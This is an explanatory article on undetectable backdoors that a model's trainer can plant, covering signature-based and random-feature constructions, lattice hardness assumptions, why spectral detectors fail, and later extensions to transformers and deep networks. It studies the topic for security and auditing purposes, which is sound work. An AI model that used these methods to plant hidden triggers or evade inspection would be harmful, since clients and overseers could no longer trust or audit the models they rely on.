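# Undetectable backdoors planted by whoever trains a model, and the risk of training on one machine

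## Why training on one machine is a single point of failure

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret change the model's output on inputs they choose. For everyone else, the model works as expected. For years, some researchers planted backdoors in test models and others developed ways to find them, but neither group could prove much. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) then proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, under some standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof covers any model if the tester can only try inputs, and a few simple kinds of model if the tester can also look inside.

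That is a problem because most people who rely on a model did not train it. Training takes expensive hardware and scarce expertise, so it happens on a machine or cluster controlled by another party, the trainer. Everyone else gets the finished model file or only the model's answers.

### What the trainer can change

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training begins by filling the list with random numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, networks that start without this randomness tend to get stuck in poor configurations. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates a set of nudges to the weights, called the gradient, that would make the loss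 smaller. It applies the nudges and repeats this with new batches until the results are good, and the final list of numbers is the model.

All of the ingredients pass through the trainer's hands. A set of MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), *Backdoors in ML Models*, has a short list of things an adversary might modify, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, sort the published attacks along similar lines. Put together, the list looks like this:

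- The data. The trainer can slip in examples that teach the network to connect some pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, with an answer of the trainer's choosing.
- The order of the data. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that reshuffling honest examples may already be enough to make a model perform badly.
- The loss. Some published attacks add a second, malicious objective to the formula, so the network learns the official task and the attacker's task together.
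- The randomness. The starting weights should come from a fair random number generator, and the trainer runs the generator.
- The code. A modified training program could, for instance, get the answer wrong for everyone from a particular zip code.
- The final weights. The trainer can train honestly and then edit the file.

The last item should worry an auditor the most, because someone could check every training example and every line of code and still receive a model with a backdoor if nothing links the delivered file to the run that supposedly produced it.

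### One corrupted machine is enough

In a common layout for distributed training, machines called workers compute gradients on different slices of the data. A central machine, the parameter server, averages the gradients and updates the weights. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis studied what happens when parts of such a system behave arbitrarily, which computer scientists call Byzantine behaviour. A corrupted worker can send a biased gradient and skew the average. A corrupted parameter server is worse, because the adversary who hacked it "can write whatever it wants to the final model".

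The model is whatever the central machine holds when training stops, so honest updates offer no protection if someone overwrites the result after the last one. Engineers call such a machine a single point of failure because its fault or corruption is enough to corrupt the whole result. El Mhamdi and colleagues were mostly concerned with sabotage that leaves the model close to useless. A client would notice that, but might be unable to detect a backdoor.

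Large models train on thousands of chips, but redundancy only helps when the parts fail separately. The system that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose can survive *f* corrupt workers if there are at least 2*f* + 1 workers in total, so with 10,000 workers it could survive 4,999 corrupt ones. (Plain averaging has no such protection.) But if one operator administers all 10,000, with the same passwords and software on each, an adversary who controls the operator controls every worker, far more than the system can survive. El Mhamdi and colleagues already treat colluding machines as a single adversary with its own covert network. By the same logic, a building full of chips under one operator counts as one machine, however many chips it holds. Splitting the training among several operators who don't trust each other might remove this single point of failure.

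El Mhamdi and colleagues group software bugs, hardware defects and hacked machines together, which makes sense for an algorithm that has to tolerate all of them. An analysis of backdoors should distinguish between these causes.

A faulty chip can ruin a model or make it a little worse, but random errors are extremely unlikely to produce a backdoor that responds to one particular key. An outside intruder can plant one on purpose, but has to get past the trainer's staff, and the trainer is a victim with every reason to help investigate. An insider already has a legitimate login and may need little access. In some of the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with the random number generator.

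A malicious trainer owns the logs as well as the machine. Access controls and a second reviewer for every code change are sensible measures against intruders and insiders, but they don't protect a client from a malicious trainer, who writes the records the client would check. The client can't easily tell from the finished model whether the threat is an intruder, an insider or the trainer.

### The bank and the loan classifier

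Goldwasser and colleagues explain the danger with an invented example in which a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier. The classifier approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. To check its accuracy, the bank runs it on real cases it has kept from Snoogle and compares the results with the correct answers. This standard check works well, and Snoogle would struggle to pass off a bad classifier as a good one.

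Accuracy is an average over typical customers. If the bank tests 10,000 held-out applications and sees nothing odd, it can be about 95% confident that odd behaviour affects fewer than 3 applications in 10,000. That is decent quality control, but Snoogle could build a backdoor that an ordinary application triggers with a probability of, say, 1 in 2^128. The chance that the bank's test triggers it is then around 3 in 10^35, and no realistic increase in the number of test cases would make that likely.

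In the example, Snoogle creates applications that exploit the backdoor on purpose, by selling a "profile-cleaning" service. The service tells customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the bank's classifier approves them. The held-out cases come from the distribution of honest customers, so the bank has no sample of these altered applications.

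An undetectable backdoor can't make the classifier less accurate than an honestly trained one, because the bank could then detect it by measuring accuracy. The classifier's high accuracy is therefore no evidence that whoever trained it was honest.

### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

To prove anything about backdoors, one needs a definition. Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws examples from the data and returns a classifier *h*. For the bank, *h*(*x*) is +1 if the classifier approves application *x* and −1 if it refuses. A backdoor is then a pair of algorithms:

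- Backdoor replaces Train. It draws on the same kind of data and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret, the backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the backdoor key, and returns an altered input *x′*. The distance between *x* and *x′* must stay below a fixed small bound, and the decision must flip: *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The change from *x* to *x′* is the trigger. If the model outputs a score instead of a yes or no, Activate also takes as input the attacker's chosen extreme score and brings the output close to it.

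The change that triggers a backdoor resembles an adversarial example, a small change to an input that makes an honestly trained model go wrong. Anyone may find a natural adversarial example by searching, whereas a backdoor is meant for whoever holds the key. A backdoor can also work with far smaller changes. Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of the change at roughly √*d* for natural adversarial examples and roughly *d*^ε for their backdoors, where *d* is how many numbers the input contains and ε is small. For a million numbers and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these sizes are about 1,000 and 4 respectively.

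In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) use a version of Activate that, instead of flipping a decision, produces a distinct, possibly distant input on which the model's output barely changes. This wouldn't help get a refused loan approved, but it could help someone force a false match, or a missed one, in a system that compares inputs.

### The tester's game

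"Undetectable" also needs a definition, and cryptographers define it with a guessing game. A referee secretly flips a coin to choose between a clean model and a backdoored one, then gives the chosen model to a tester, who has to guess which it is. In Choudhary and colleagues' version, the tester knows the general method of attack and has access to the data distribution, but doesn't know the attacker's random choices, the trigger or the output the attacker is aiming for.

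If the tester guesses right with probability *p*, the tester's advantage is |2*p* − 1|. Pure guessing gives 0, being right three times out of four gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

Most of the results concern testers that are efficient in a technical sense. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 256, *n*³ is about 17 million steps, which a laptop can finish in a moment. Trying every 256-bit key takes up to 2^256 steps, a number with 78 digits. No computer will ever finish that search, a limit that encryption also relies on.

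Clean and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually drops below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and one over every higher power of *n*. This definition covers every efficient test anyone could invent, so meeting it is a stronger result than evading a list of existing detectors. However, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved, and a statement about growing *n* doesn't by itself establish how safe the attacker is from detection at a particular size.

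There are three grades of undetectability, depending on what the tester gets to see and how much computing power the tester has.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can win the game by querying the model without seeing its weights. The tester may choose the queries cleverly and send as many as polynomial time allows, which is much more than the bank did with its held-out cases.

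A backdoor is white-box undetectable if efficient testers can't detect it even when they have the model's architecture and all its weights. In Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' definition, they also get the training data. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that this is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because a tester with the weights can run any query that a black-box tester could and can also examine the internals. Such a backdoor is also much harder to build. An attacker who only has to worry about queries can add a separate rule to the model, since nobody will look inside, but to get past a white-box tester, the weights as a whole have to look like the result of honest training.

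A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a tester with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in detecting it. The best advantage any tester can reach equals the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, weights included. Bogdanov and colleagues require this distance to shrink towards zero. Their attacker knows a backdoor key. An unlimited tester could find it by trying every possibility, but would still learn almost nothing about whether the model was backdoored, because honest models of the same type contain such colliding inputs too.

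Bogdanov and colleagues let the tester's advantage shrink more slowly than "negligible" requires. In their construction, it is about √(*m*/*n*), where the network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*. If *n* is 10,000 times *m*, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the best possible tester has an advantage of 0.01 and guesses right 50.5% of the time. Their guarantee therefore holds against stronger testers than the white-box definition of Goldwasser and colleagues does, but it allows those testers a slightly larger advantage.

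### Buying a model and being handed one

In practice, the tester could be a client who orders a model from a trainer and has to decide whether to trust it. Clients outsource for two main reasons, and Quanta Magazine links each to a type of undetectability. A company without machine learning experts hands over its data, leaves the design to the trainer, and tries out the result, so a black-box undetectable backdoor is enough to fool it. A company that knows exactly what it wants but lacks the computers can specify the network and the training procedure and study the weights when they arrive, so fooling it takes a white-box undetectable backdoor.

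The company that lacks only computers can also write a training specification (the agreed code, data, data order, settings and starting randomness) and check whether the trainer followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this kind of check plausible when the trainer supplies only computing power, and considerably harder when the client is also buying expertise. A client who can't say what the honest procedure would have been has no standard to check the training against.

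In the other situation, the trainer also owns the model and chooses its data and recipe. Bogdanov and colleagues note that only a few laboratories around the world train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that so many people now rely on. Nobody ordered those models to a specification. The public can query them, or download the weights if the owner releases them, but had no say in the recipe. Proof that the owner followed its own recipe is weak assurance, because an owner who wants a model with a secret loyalty could write that loyalty into the data and then follow the recipe exactly.

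The formal definition also fits poorly here, because it compares the suspect model with the output of Train, which the suspected trainer chose. Ready-made models from public repositories pose a related problem, because there is no agreed distribution of honest weights for them. Choudhary and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with a reference set of models that behave cleanly on every input, whether or not a normal training run would have produced them.

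A cluster's owner can also be a victim. If an insider or an intruder tampers with the cluster, the owner's management is in much the same position as the bank. It has a model that scores well, but it can't directly see how the model was trained. Unlike the bank, management has the authority to install checks on the machine before training starts.

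## The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient test

Goldwasser and colleagues built two main backdoors. The first uses digital signatures and is black-box undetectable. The second is white-box undetectable and is hidden in the random numbers a network starts from. It works only in networks with one hidden layer, a single layer of computation between input and output.

### A toy backdoor made from a checksum

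Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that needs no cryptography. The attacker takes an honestly trained network that receives *d* numbers and answers +1 or −1, divides those numbers into *n* groups, and picks a secret string of *n* random bits, one per group. Each group has a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of its entries are zero or above, and 0 otherwise. If all *n* parities match the secret string, the checksum passes and the backdoored network outputs the sign of one input number, whose position the attacker chose beforehand. Otherwise, it gives the original network's answer.

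Here is a small example with twelve numbers, three groups and the secret string 1, 0, 1:

| Group | Signs of the four numbers | Parity | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + − + | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | − + − − | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | + − − + | 0 | 1 |

Groups 2 and 3 don't match, so the attacker flips the sign of one number in each. Suppose the last number of group 3 determines the output. It is already positive, so the attacker flips a different number in that group, and the network outputs +1.

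With three groups, a random input passes the checksum one time in eight, often enough that someone would notice. With 128 groups the chance is 1 in 2^128, and the attacker never has to flip more than 129 signs (usually around 64). In an input of a million numbers, that is at most about one in 7,750. The numbers keep their magnitudes, so none ends up outside its normal range.

Even with this toy construction, a tester who can only send queries can do no better than guess the secret string. Until a query passes the checksum, every answer comes from the honest network and carries no information about the string.

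Anyone who reads the network's code can find this backdoor, because the groups and the secret string are built in as ordinary gates. Whoever finds them can also use the backdoor. A person who knows only the groups can recover the string from a single triggered input, because the parities of that input are the string. In the bank example, other people could then sell the same profile-cleaning service as Snoogle, the dishonest company.

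### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The toy example fails because checking the secret and passing the check require the same information. Digital signatures avoid this by using a secret signing key to produce signatures on messages and a public verification key that anyone can use to check them. In a secure scheme, a polynomial-time attacker who has the verification key and can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature.

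Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model's input as a string of bits and cut it into three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, *σ*). Almost everything is in *w*, then comes a single bit *y*, and the last *n* bits, *σ*, are where a signature would fit. If *h* is the honest model, the backdoored one is:

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

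The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves *w* unchanged, sets *y* to 0 for an approval or 1 for a refusal, signs the pair, and writes the signature over the last *n* bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits.

If signatures are 512 bits long, that makes 513 bits. In a photograph with a million brightness values, the attacker can store them in the least significant bits of 513 values, changing each value by at most one step out of 256. A loan application has less room. The last digits of a requested amount can't hold 512 bits, and the proof needs an input longer than the signature, so Snoogle would want a form with long text fields or scanned documents.

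The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable (nobody can learn to make new triggers by studying old ones). A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers have shown that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but Bogdanov and colleagues call their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption. Without them, there would be no secure signatures and very little other cryptography.

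The backdoor can be added to a classifier produced by any training procedure. The attacker wraps the signature check around the finished classifier, and doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of how the classifier works.

Suppose an efficient tester could tell the two models apart by querying them. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the tester must sometimes send such an input. A forger could then break the signature scheme by building the backdoored model with the verification key (the signing key isn't needed), running the tester on it, and finding a valid signature among the tester's queries.

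The forger in this argument has the complete code of the backdoored model. So even with that code, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

### Triggers that nobody else can copy

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two outsiders who both have the backdoored model. The second can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as polynomial time allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if these extra examples give the second outsider at most a negligible improvement in finding a new pair of close inputs with different outputs. The definition uses a comparison because a model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find. Most models, with or without a backdoor, would fail a definition that required outsiders to find no such pairs.

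To prevent cheating, the triggered input in the new pair must not be one the outsider received. Otherwise, the outsider could take an old triggered input, change a bit or two so that the signature no longer verifies, and present the two as a new pair.

The signature backdoor passes this test. The outsider who has only the model can generate a new pair of keys, swap the new verification key into the model, and produce any number of triggered examples, which are as useful for study as the real ones. If studying them leads to a new adversarial example, that example either contains a valid signature, which would be a forgery, or works without one, in which case it is a natural adversarial example and would have worked on the original model anyway.

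This lets Snoogle sell to each customer separately. The signature covers *w*, so each altered application works only for the customer who bought it, and editing the income or the address breaks it. Even if a thousand customers pooled their altered applications, they could not produce one for a friend. Likewise, a bank that catches a cheat still cannot make more triggers for its own tests.

### What someone finds in the code

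A person who reads the model's code can find the signature backdoor, because the verification procedure runs alongside the original network and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to conceal it in their main construction. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a tester who has the weights can look at the verification circuit directly. The tester would then know that the model has a backdoor and could use the verification key to recognise triggered inputs, but still couldn't create any.

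An attacker might try to disguise the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that four network layers built from step functions and sine waves can carry out the verification procedure of an existing lattice-based signature scheme. Adding this verifier to a network that already has at least four layers doesn't make the network deeper. They expect the result to look more like an ordinary trained network, but couldn't prove that it would fool an inspector.

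Another possible way to hide a backdoor is obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. The standard guarantee for obfuscation is too weak here, because a scrambled program may hide how it works and still look nothing like the output of honest training. An inspector only needs to notice that difference to detect the tampering.

### Random features

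To hide from someone who sees every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues start from a part of training that is supposed to look random. Their target is a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces networks of this form:

*h*(*x*) = sgn( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

The sum runs over *m* hidden units. Each unit has a vector *g*ᵢ of *d* weights, all drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The unit multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results, which is written ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩. It then adds *b*ᵢ, a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the cosine. Each unit is like a wave that crosses the space of inputs in a random direction.

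Training adjusts only the output weights *w*ᵢ, which determine how much each wave counts, and leaves the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ unchanged. The classifier's answer is the sign of the weighted sum. People use this method because, with enough waves, it comes close to the Gaussian kernel, a well-known method that is much slower.

The attack replaces the distribution of the *g*ᵢ with one that has a secret direction built in but that no efficient test can distinguish from the original.

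### The hard problem behind it

The replacement comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang published in 2021. Someone receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a vector of *d* normal random numbers and *z* lies between 0 and 1. Either *z* is purely random, or there is a secret direction *s* (a vector of length 1) and

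*z* = *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

where *γ* is a scaling factor of at least 2√*d* and *e* is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. If *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ is 7.310 and the error is 0.002, then *z* is 0.312. The task is to decide whether the *z* values are random or come from a secret direction.

Without the "mod 1", this would be ordinary linear regression, and a laptop would find *s* immediately. Throwing away the whole-number part makes the problem hard, as far as anyone knows.

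There is good evidence that CLWE is hard. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for randomly generated CLWE problems would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in every lattice, including the most difficult. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers: estimating the length of the shortest vector up to a polynomial factor, or finding a full set of independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. The encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on problems of this kind.

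Goldwasser and colleagues get backdoored weights from CLWE by keeping only the vectors *y* for which *z* is very close to 1/2. For these vectors, *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ is always close to a half-integer such as 6.5 or 7.5. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the secret direction, which is why the distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes". For *d* = 100 and *γ* = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, so there are about 40 of them between −1 and 1. Someone who looked along the right direction would see the layers clearly, but from almost any other direction the points look like normal random numbers, and in 100 dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

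### Half a turn

The backdoor key, *γs*, is the secret direction *s* multiplied by the scaling factor *γ*. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the key to the input.

For each hidden unit, ⟨*g*ᵢ, key⟩ is close to a half-integer, because the attacker drew *g*ᵢ from the pancakes. Adding the key therefore moves what is inside the cosine by some whole number of turns plus half a turn. The whole turns make no difference, since a cosine repeats after each one. The half turn reverses its sign:

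cos(2π(*z* + 1/2)) = −cos(2π*z*)

In a unit where *z* is 0.1 turns, the cosine is 0.81. If the key adds 7.5 turns, *z* becomes 7.6, which has the same cosine as 0.6, or −0.81. The cosine changes sign like this in every unit. The output weights don't change, so the whole sum changes sign too, and an approval becomes a refusal or the other way round.

The layers have some thickness, so the reversal isn't exact. Goldwasser and colleagues make the layers thin enough that the total error can't exceed the sum itself, assuming that the sum is never extremely close to zero on the inputs that matter. This assumption barely limits the attacker, because decisions on inputs right at the boundary between approval and refusal are easy to flip by ordinary means.

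Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present a variant with layers at whole numbers instead of half-integers. Adding the key then doesn't change the output, however long the key is, so the attacker can produce two very different inputs with the same output.

Finally, Goldwasser and colleagues make the key sparse, so that the trigger changes only a few of the input numbers. They apply the pancake distribution to a random selection of coordinates and use normal random numbers everywhere else. For an input of a million numbers, the key might occupy 100 of them and have a length of 20. This weakens security, because the underlying lattice problem has only as many dimensions as the key has entries, and 100 is well below what lattice-based encryption uses. A key with 1,000 entries would be safer, but its length is about 63. The trigger can be made "as small as you like" only if inputs keep growing. For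 an input of a given size, the attacker has to compromise between a small trigger and strong security.

### Only the random numbers are false

The malicious trainer uses the client's data and code, trains the output weights by any method the client likes, and samples the *b*ᵢ honestly. Only the source of the random vectors *g*ᵢ changes. The trainer can even hand over all of these vectors afterwards as a record of the randomness used, and they will pass for genuine.

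The proof of white-box undetectability starts with a batch of vectors that are either normal random numbers or pancakes. Anyone can feed them into the honest training program, which produces an honest network from the normal vectors and a backdoored one from the pancakes. An efficient test that distinguished the networks would therefore also distinguish the vectors, and so solve the lattice problems.

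Even if a client demanded a mathematical proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data, the trainer could supply a valid proof for a backdoored model. The client would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were generated randomly.

### A version for ReLU networks

Most modern networks use other functions instead of cosines, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box backdoor, for a network that computes ReLU(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) with random *g*ᵢ, averages the results, and answers +1 if the average is above a threshold.

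This time the attacker draws the *g*ᵢ with slightly more variance, 1 + *θ* instead of 1, along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input spreads the values ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ more widely. Since the ReLU sets negative values to zero, a wider spread raises the average, which is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, and pushes the network over the threshold. The backdoor can change the output only from −1 to +1, which is enough for a loan applicant who wants a rejection changed to an approval.

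Finding a direction of extra variance that involves few coordinates is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The argument that it is hard relies on the planted clique conjecture. For example, each pair of people in a population of 10,000 might be friends with probability 1/2, except that someone has secretly chosen a small group and made all its members friends with each other. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect this if the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 100. The evidence that lattice problems are hard is stronger, because planted clique is a conjecture about typical cases with no worst-case guarantee behind it.

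The sketch's stated parameter range also includes backdoors that a tester could detect. One example within that range has a million inputs, a million hidden units, *θ* = 1 and a secret direction spread evenly over 100 coordinates. The weights on those coordinates have a variance of 1.01 rather than 1. With a million units, a tester can measure each variance to within about 0.0014, so all 100 coordinates would stand out by roughly seven times the measurement error. To avoid this, the attacker would need a weaker signal or many more coordinates. The trigger is also large, since the construction needs it to be longer than the inputs, which have length 1. The ReLU version is best read as a sign that the template may carry over to other networks.

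### Why spectral detectors fail

Several of the best-known backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which look for a direction in which the data, or a network's internal values, vary more than they should. This works well against attackers who slip poisoned examples into the training data, because those examples tend to shift the network's internal values in a common direction. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues plant their backdoor without altering the training data.

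Such a detector cannot find the pancakes. Along the secret direction, the points lie in layers 0.05 apart instead of being spread smoothly, but the layers follow the same bell curve, so the variance is still 1 to many decimal places. The variance is also 1 in every other direction. Only the fine structure differs, and a detector needs the secret direction to find that difference.

The lattice assumption already rules out every efficient detector. Earlier researchers also proved that, for problems closely related to CLWE, algorithms that rely only on statistical averages of the data need more than polynomial effort. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as evidence, independent of the lattice assumption, that spectral methods and others would fail. A tester with unlimited computing power and enough hidden units to examine could still try one direction after another until the stripes appeared,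 so the backdoor is white-box undetectable but not statistically undetectable.

### What the Fourier key is worth

The white-box result has serious limits. It uses a network with one hidden layer, and that layer stays random. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, which could blur the pancakes until the key stops working. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Signature backdoors usually survive it. Whether anything similar is possible in deep networks is a separate question.

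The key is also easy to steal. The trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after profile-cleaning, including Snoogle's first customer, can subtract one from the other to get the key. They can then flip any decision they like, or expose the scheme by giving the key to the bank. The bank can check in seconds that ⟨*g*ᵢ, key⟩ is close to a half-integer for every hidden unit, which would essentially never happen by chance. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues listed making a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable as an open problem.

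The most damaging objection, raised later, is that anyone can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the Fourier-feature backdoor's key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key holder can do to what an efficient adversary can do without the key, and they count a backdoor as meaningful only if that ratio is above one. They put the ratio for the Fourier-feature backdoor below one. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation and don't give a derivation.

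The sizes involved suggest why it is true. A key with 100 entries has length 20, but the waves in this network are so short that moving an input by a length of just 1 in a random direction shifts each cosine by about a full turn, more for some units and less for others. The network's sum averages almost exactly zero over many such moves, so some of them must flip its sign. A few tries should normally be enough to find one, and that move is a twentieth of the length of the official trigger.

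The key is still useful because it works on every input at the first attempt, without any access to the model. Someone without the key has to test several changes on the model, which a loan applicant usually can't do with a bank's classifier. But unlike the signature backdoor, this one doesn't give the trainer a power that nobody else has.

### What this means for certifying robustness

A model is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer much. Researchers have put a lot of work into methods that certify a given model as robust, and Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to this certification.

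Some fragility is unavoidable. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain this with a theorem by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. If inputs are strings of a million random bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, then about 99% of all inputs are within 3,000 bit flips of one it gets wrong. The √*d* estimate for natural adversarial examples comes from this theorem, which assumes that the bits are independent, though in real data they are not. A certificate is therefore worth asking for only when the changes are smaller than that estimate, as with the 513 bits of a signature trigger.

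Suppose someone invents an ideal training algorithm whose models have no adversarial examples below this size. A malicious trainer runs it and adds an undetectable backdoor, so that every input to the resulting model has an adversarial example close by. If an efficient certifier approved the robust model and rejected the backdoored one, it would distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability. The certifier must therefore treat them alike, either wrongly approving the backdoored model or rejecting the robust one as well. The argument applies to any robust training algorithm, including future ones, as long as the backdoor is undetectable to a certifier with that kind of access.

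The signature backdoor works with every training algorithm, so a certifier that only queries the model can't vouch for any model from an untrusted trainer. Even if the training algorithm is robust, every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, and because the backdoor is non-replicable, nobody without the key can find one.

The 2022 results are weaker against certifiers that read the weights, as many do. The signature circuit is visible in the weights, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply to it. The Fourier-feature backdoor is invisible, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that networks with random features resist adversarial attacks. But if a search can find adversarial examples in the backdoored network, it must also find them in honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The honest networks are then not robust at that scale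 either, and a certifier can correctly reject both kinds. To rule out certifiers that read the weights, an attacker would need a white-box undetectable backdoor in a network that is robust without it, and neither of the 2022 white-box constructions provides one. A client can also change the model instead of certifying it, for example by averaging its answers over slightly altered inputs.

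## How far the hidden constructions reach into real models

The 2022 white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover only networks with a single, random hidden layer. Their results therefore don't rule out that a buyer with the weights of a modern deep network could find any backdoor in it.

Later work has weakened this objection without removing it, by providing a proof for some deep networks and a working attack on ordinary image classifiers. But the proof requires the network to have an unusual first layer, and the attack was tested at a strength that its inventors' theorem does not cover.

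### Scrambled circuits and compiled transformers

Obfuscation seemed a poor way to hide a backdoor because a scrambled program doesn't look like a trained network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) solves this by scrambling the honest models too. As summarised in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the method converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, builds in the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network. The scrambling step uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

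The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable, and the method covers a broad class of networks, including language models. Cryptographers consider the assumptions behind this kind of obfuscation well founded, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method is far too inefficient for practical use and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary training doesn't produce such circuits, so a buyer who found one in a delivered network could reject the network.

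In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) use compiled modules instead of training to write a cryptographic function directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to all the weights, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might notice something odd in the model and still have no way to trigger the backdoor.

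The signature backdoor of 2022 has the same limitation. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra extended it to image classification in 2025, where it is again undetectable to testers who can only send queries.

### A deep network on top of a random layer

Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a deep network without any obfuscation. As in the Fourier-feature construction, the trainer changes only the random numbers in the first layer. The proof applies to networks that meet three constraints:

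1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normal random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*. Engineers sometimes use such layers because they shrink the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs.
2. The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it can't stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor. Otherwise, training can do what it likes with these layers.
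3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The backdoor produces colliding inputs, which are two different inputs with almost the same output. The trainer first picks a secret vector *z* whose entries are all +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of the first-layer matrix *A* from the normal distribution, on the condition that the row multiplied by *z* comes out almost exactly zero. For any input *x*,

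*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for *x* + *z* as for *x*, and the second constraint keeps them from greatly amplifying the small difference.

The second constraint also makes the backdoor hard for anyone else to use. Since the later layers can't shrink distances much, anyone who finds a very close collision in the output has also found one in the first layer. Finding one there requires finding a vector of whole numbers that a random matrix shrinks almost to zero, which is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

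To measure the gap, we can score each vector by its size after the matrix multiplies it, scaled so that a typical vector of +1s and −1s scores about 1. When *n* is 20 times *m*, and ignoring constants, the best known efficient algorithm finds vectors that score about 0.22, while the secret vector scores about one millionth.

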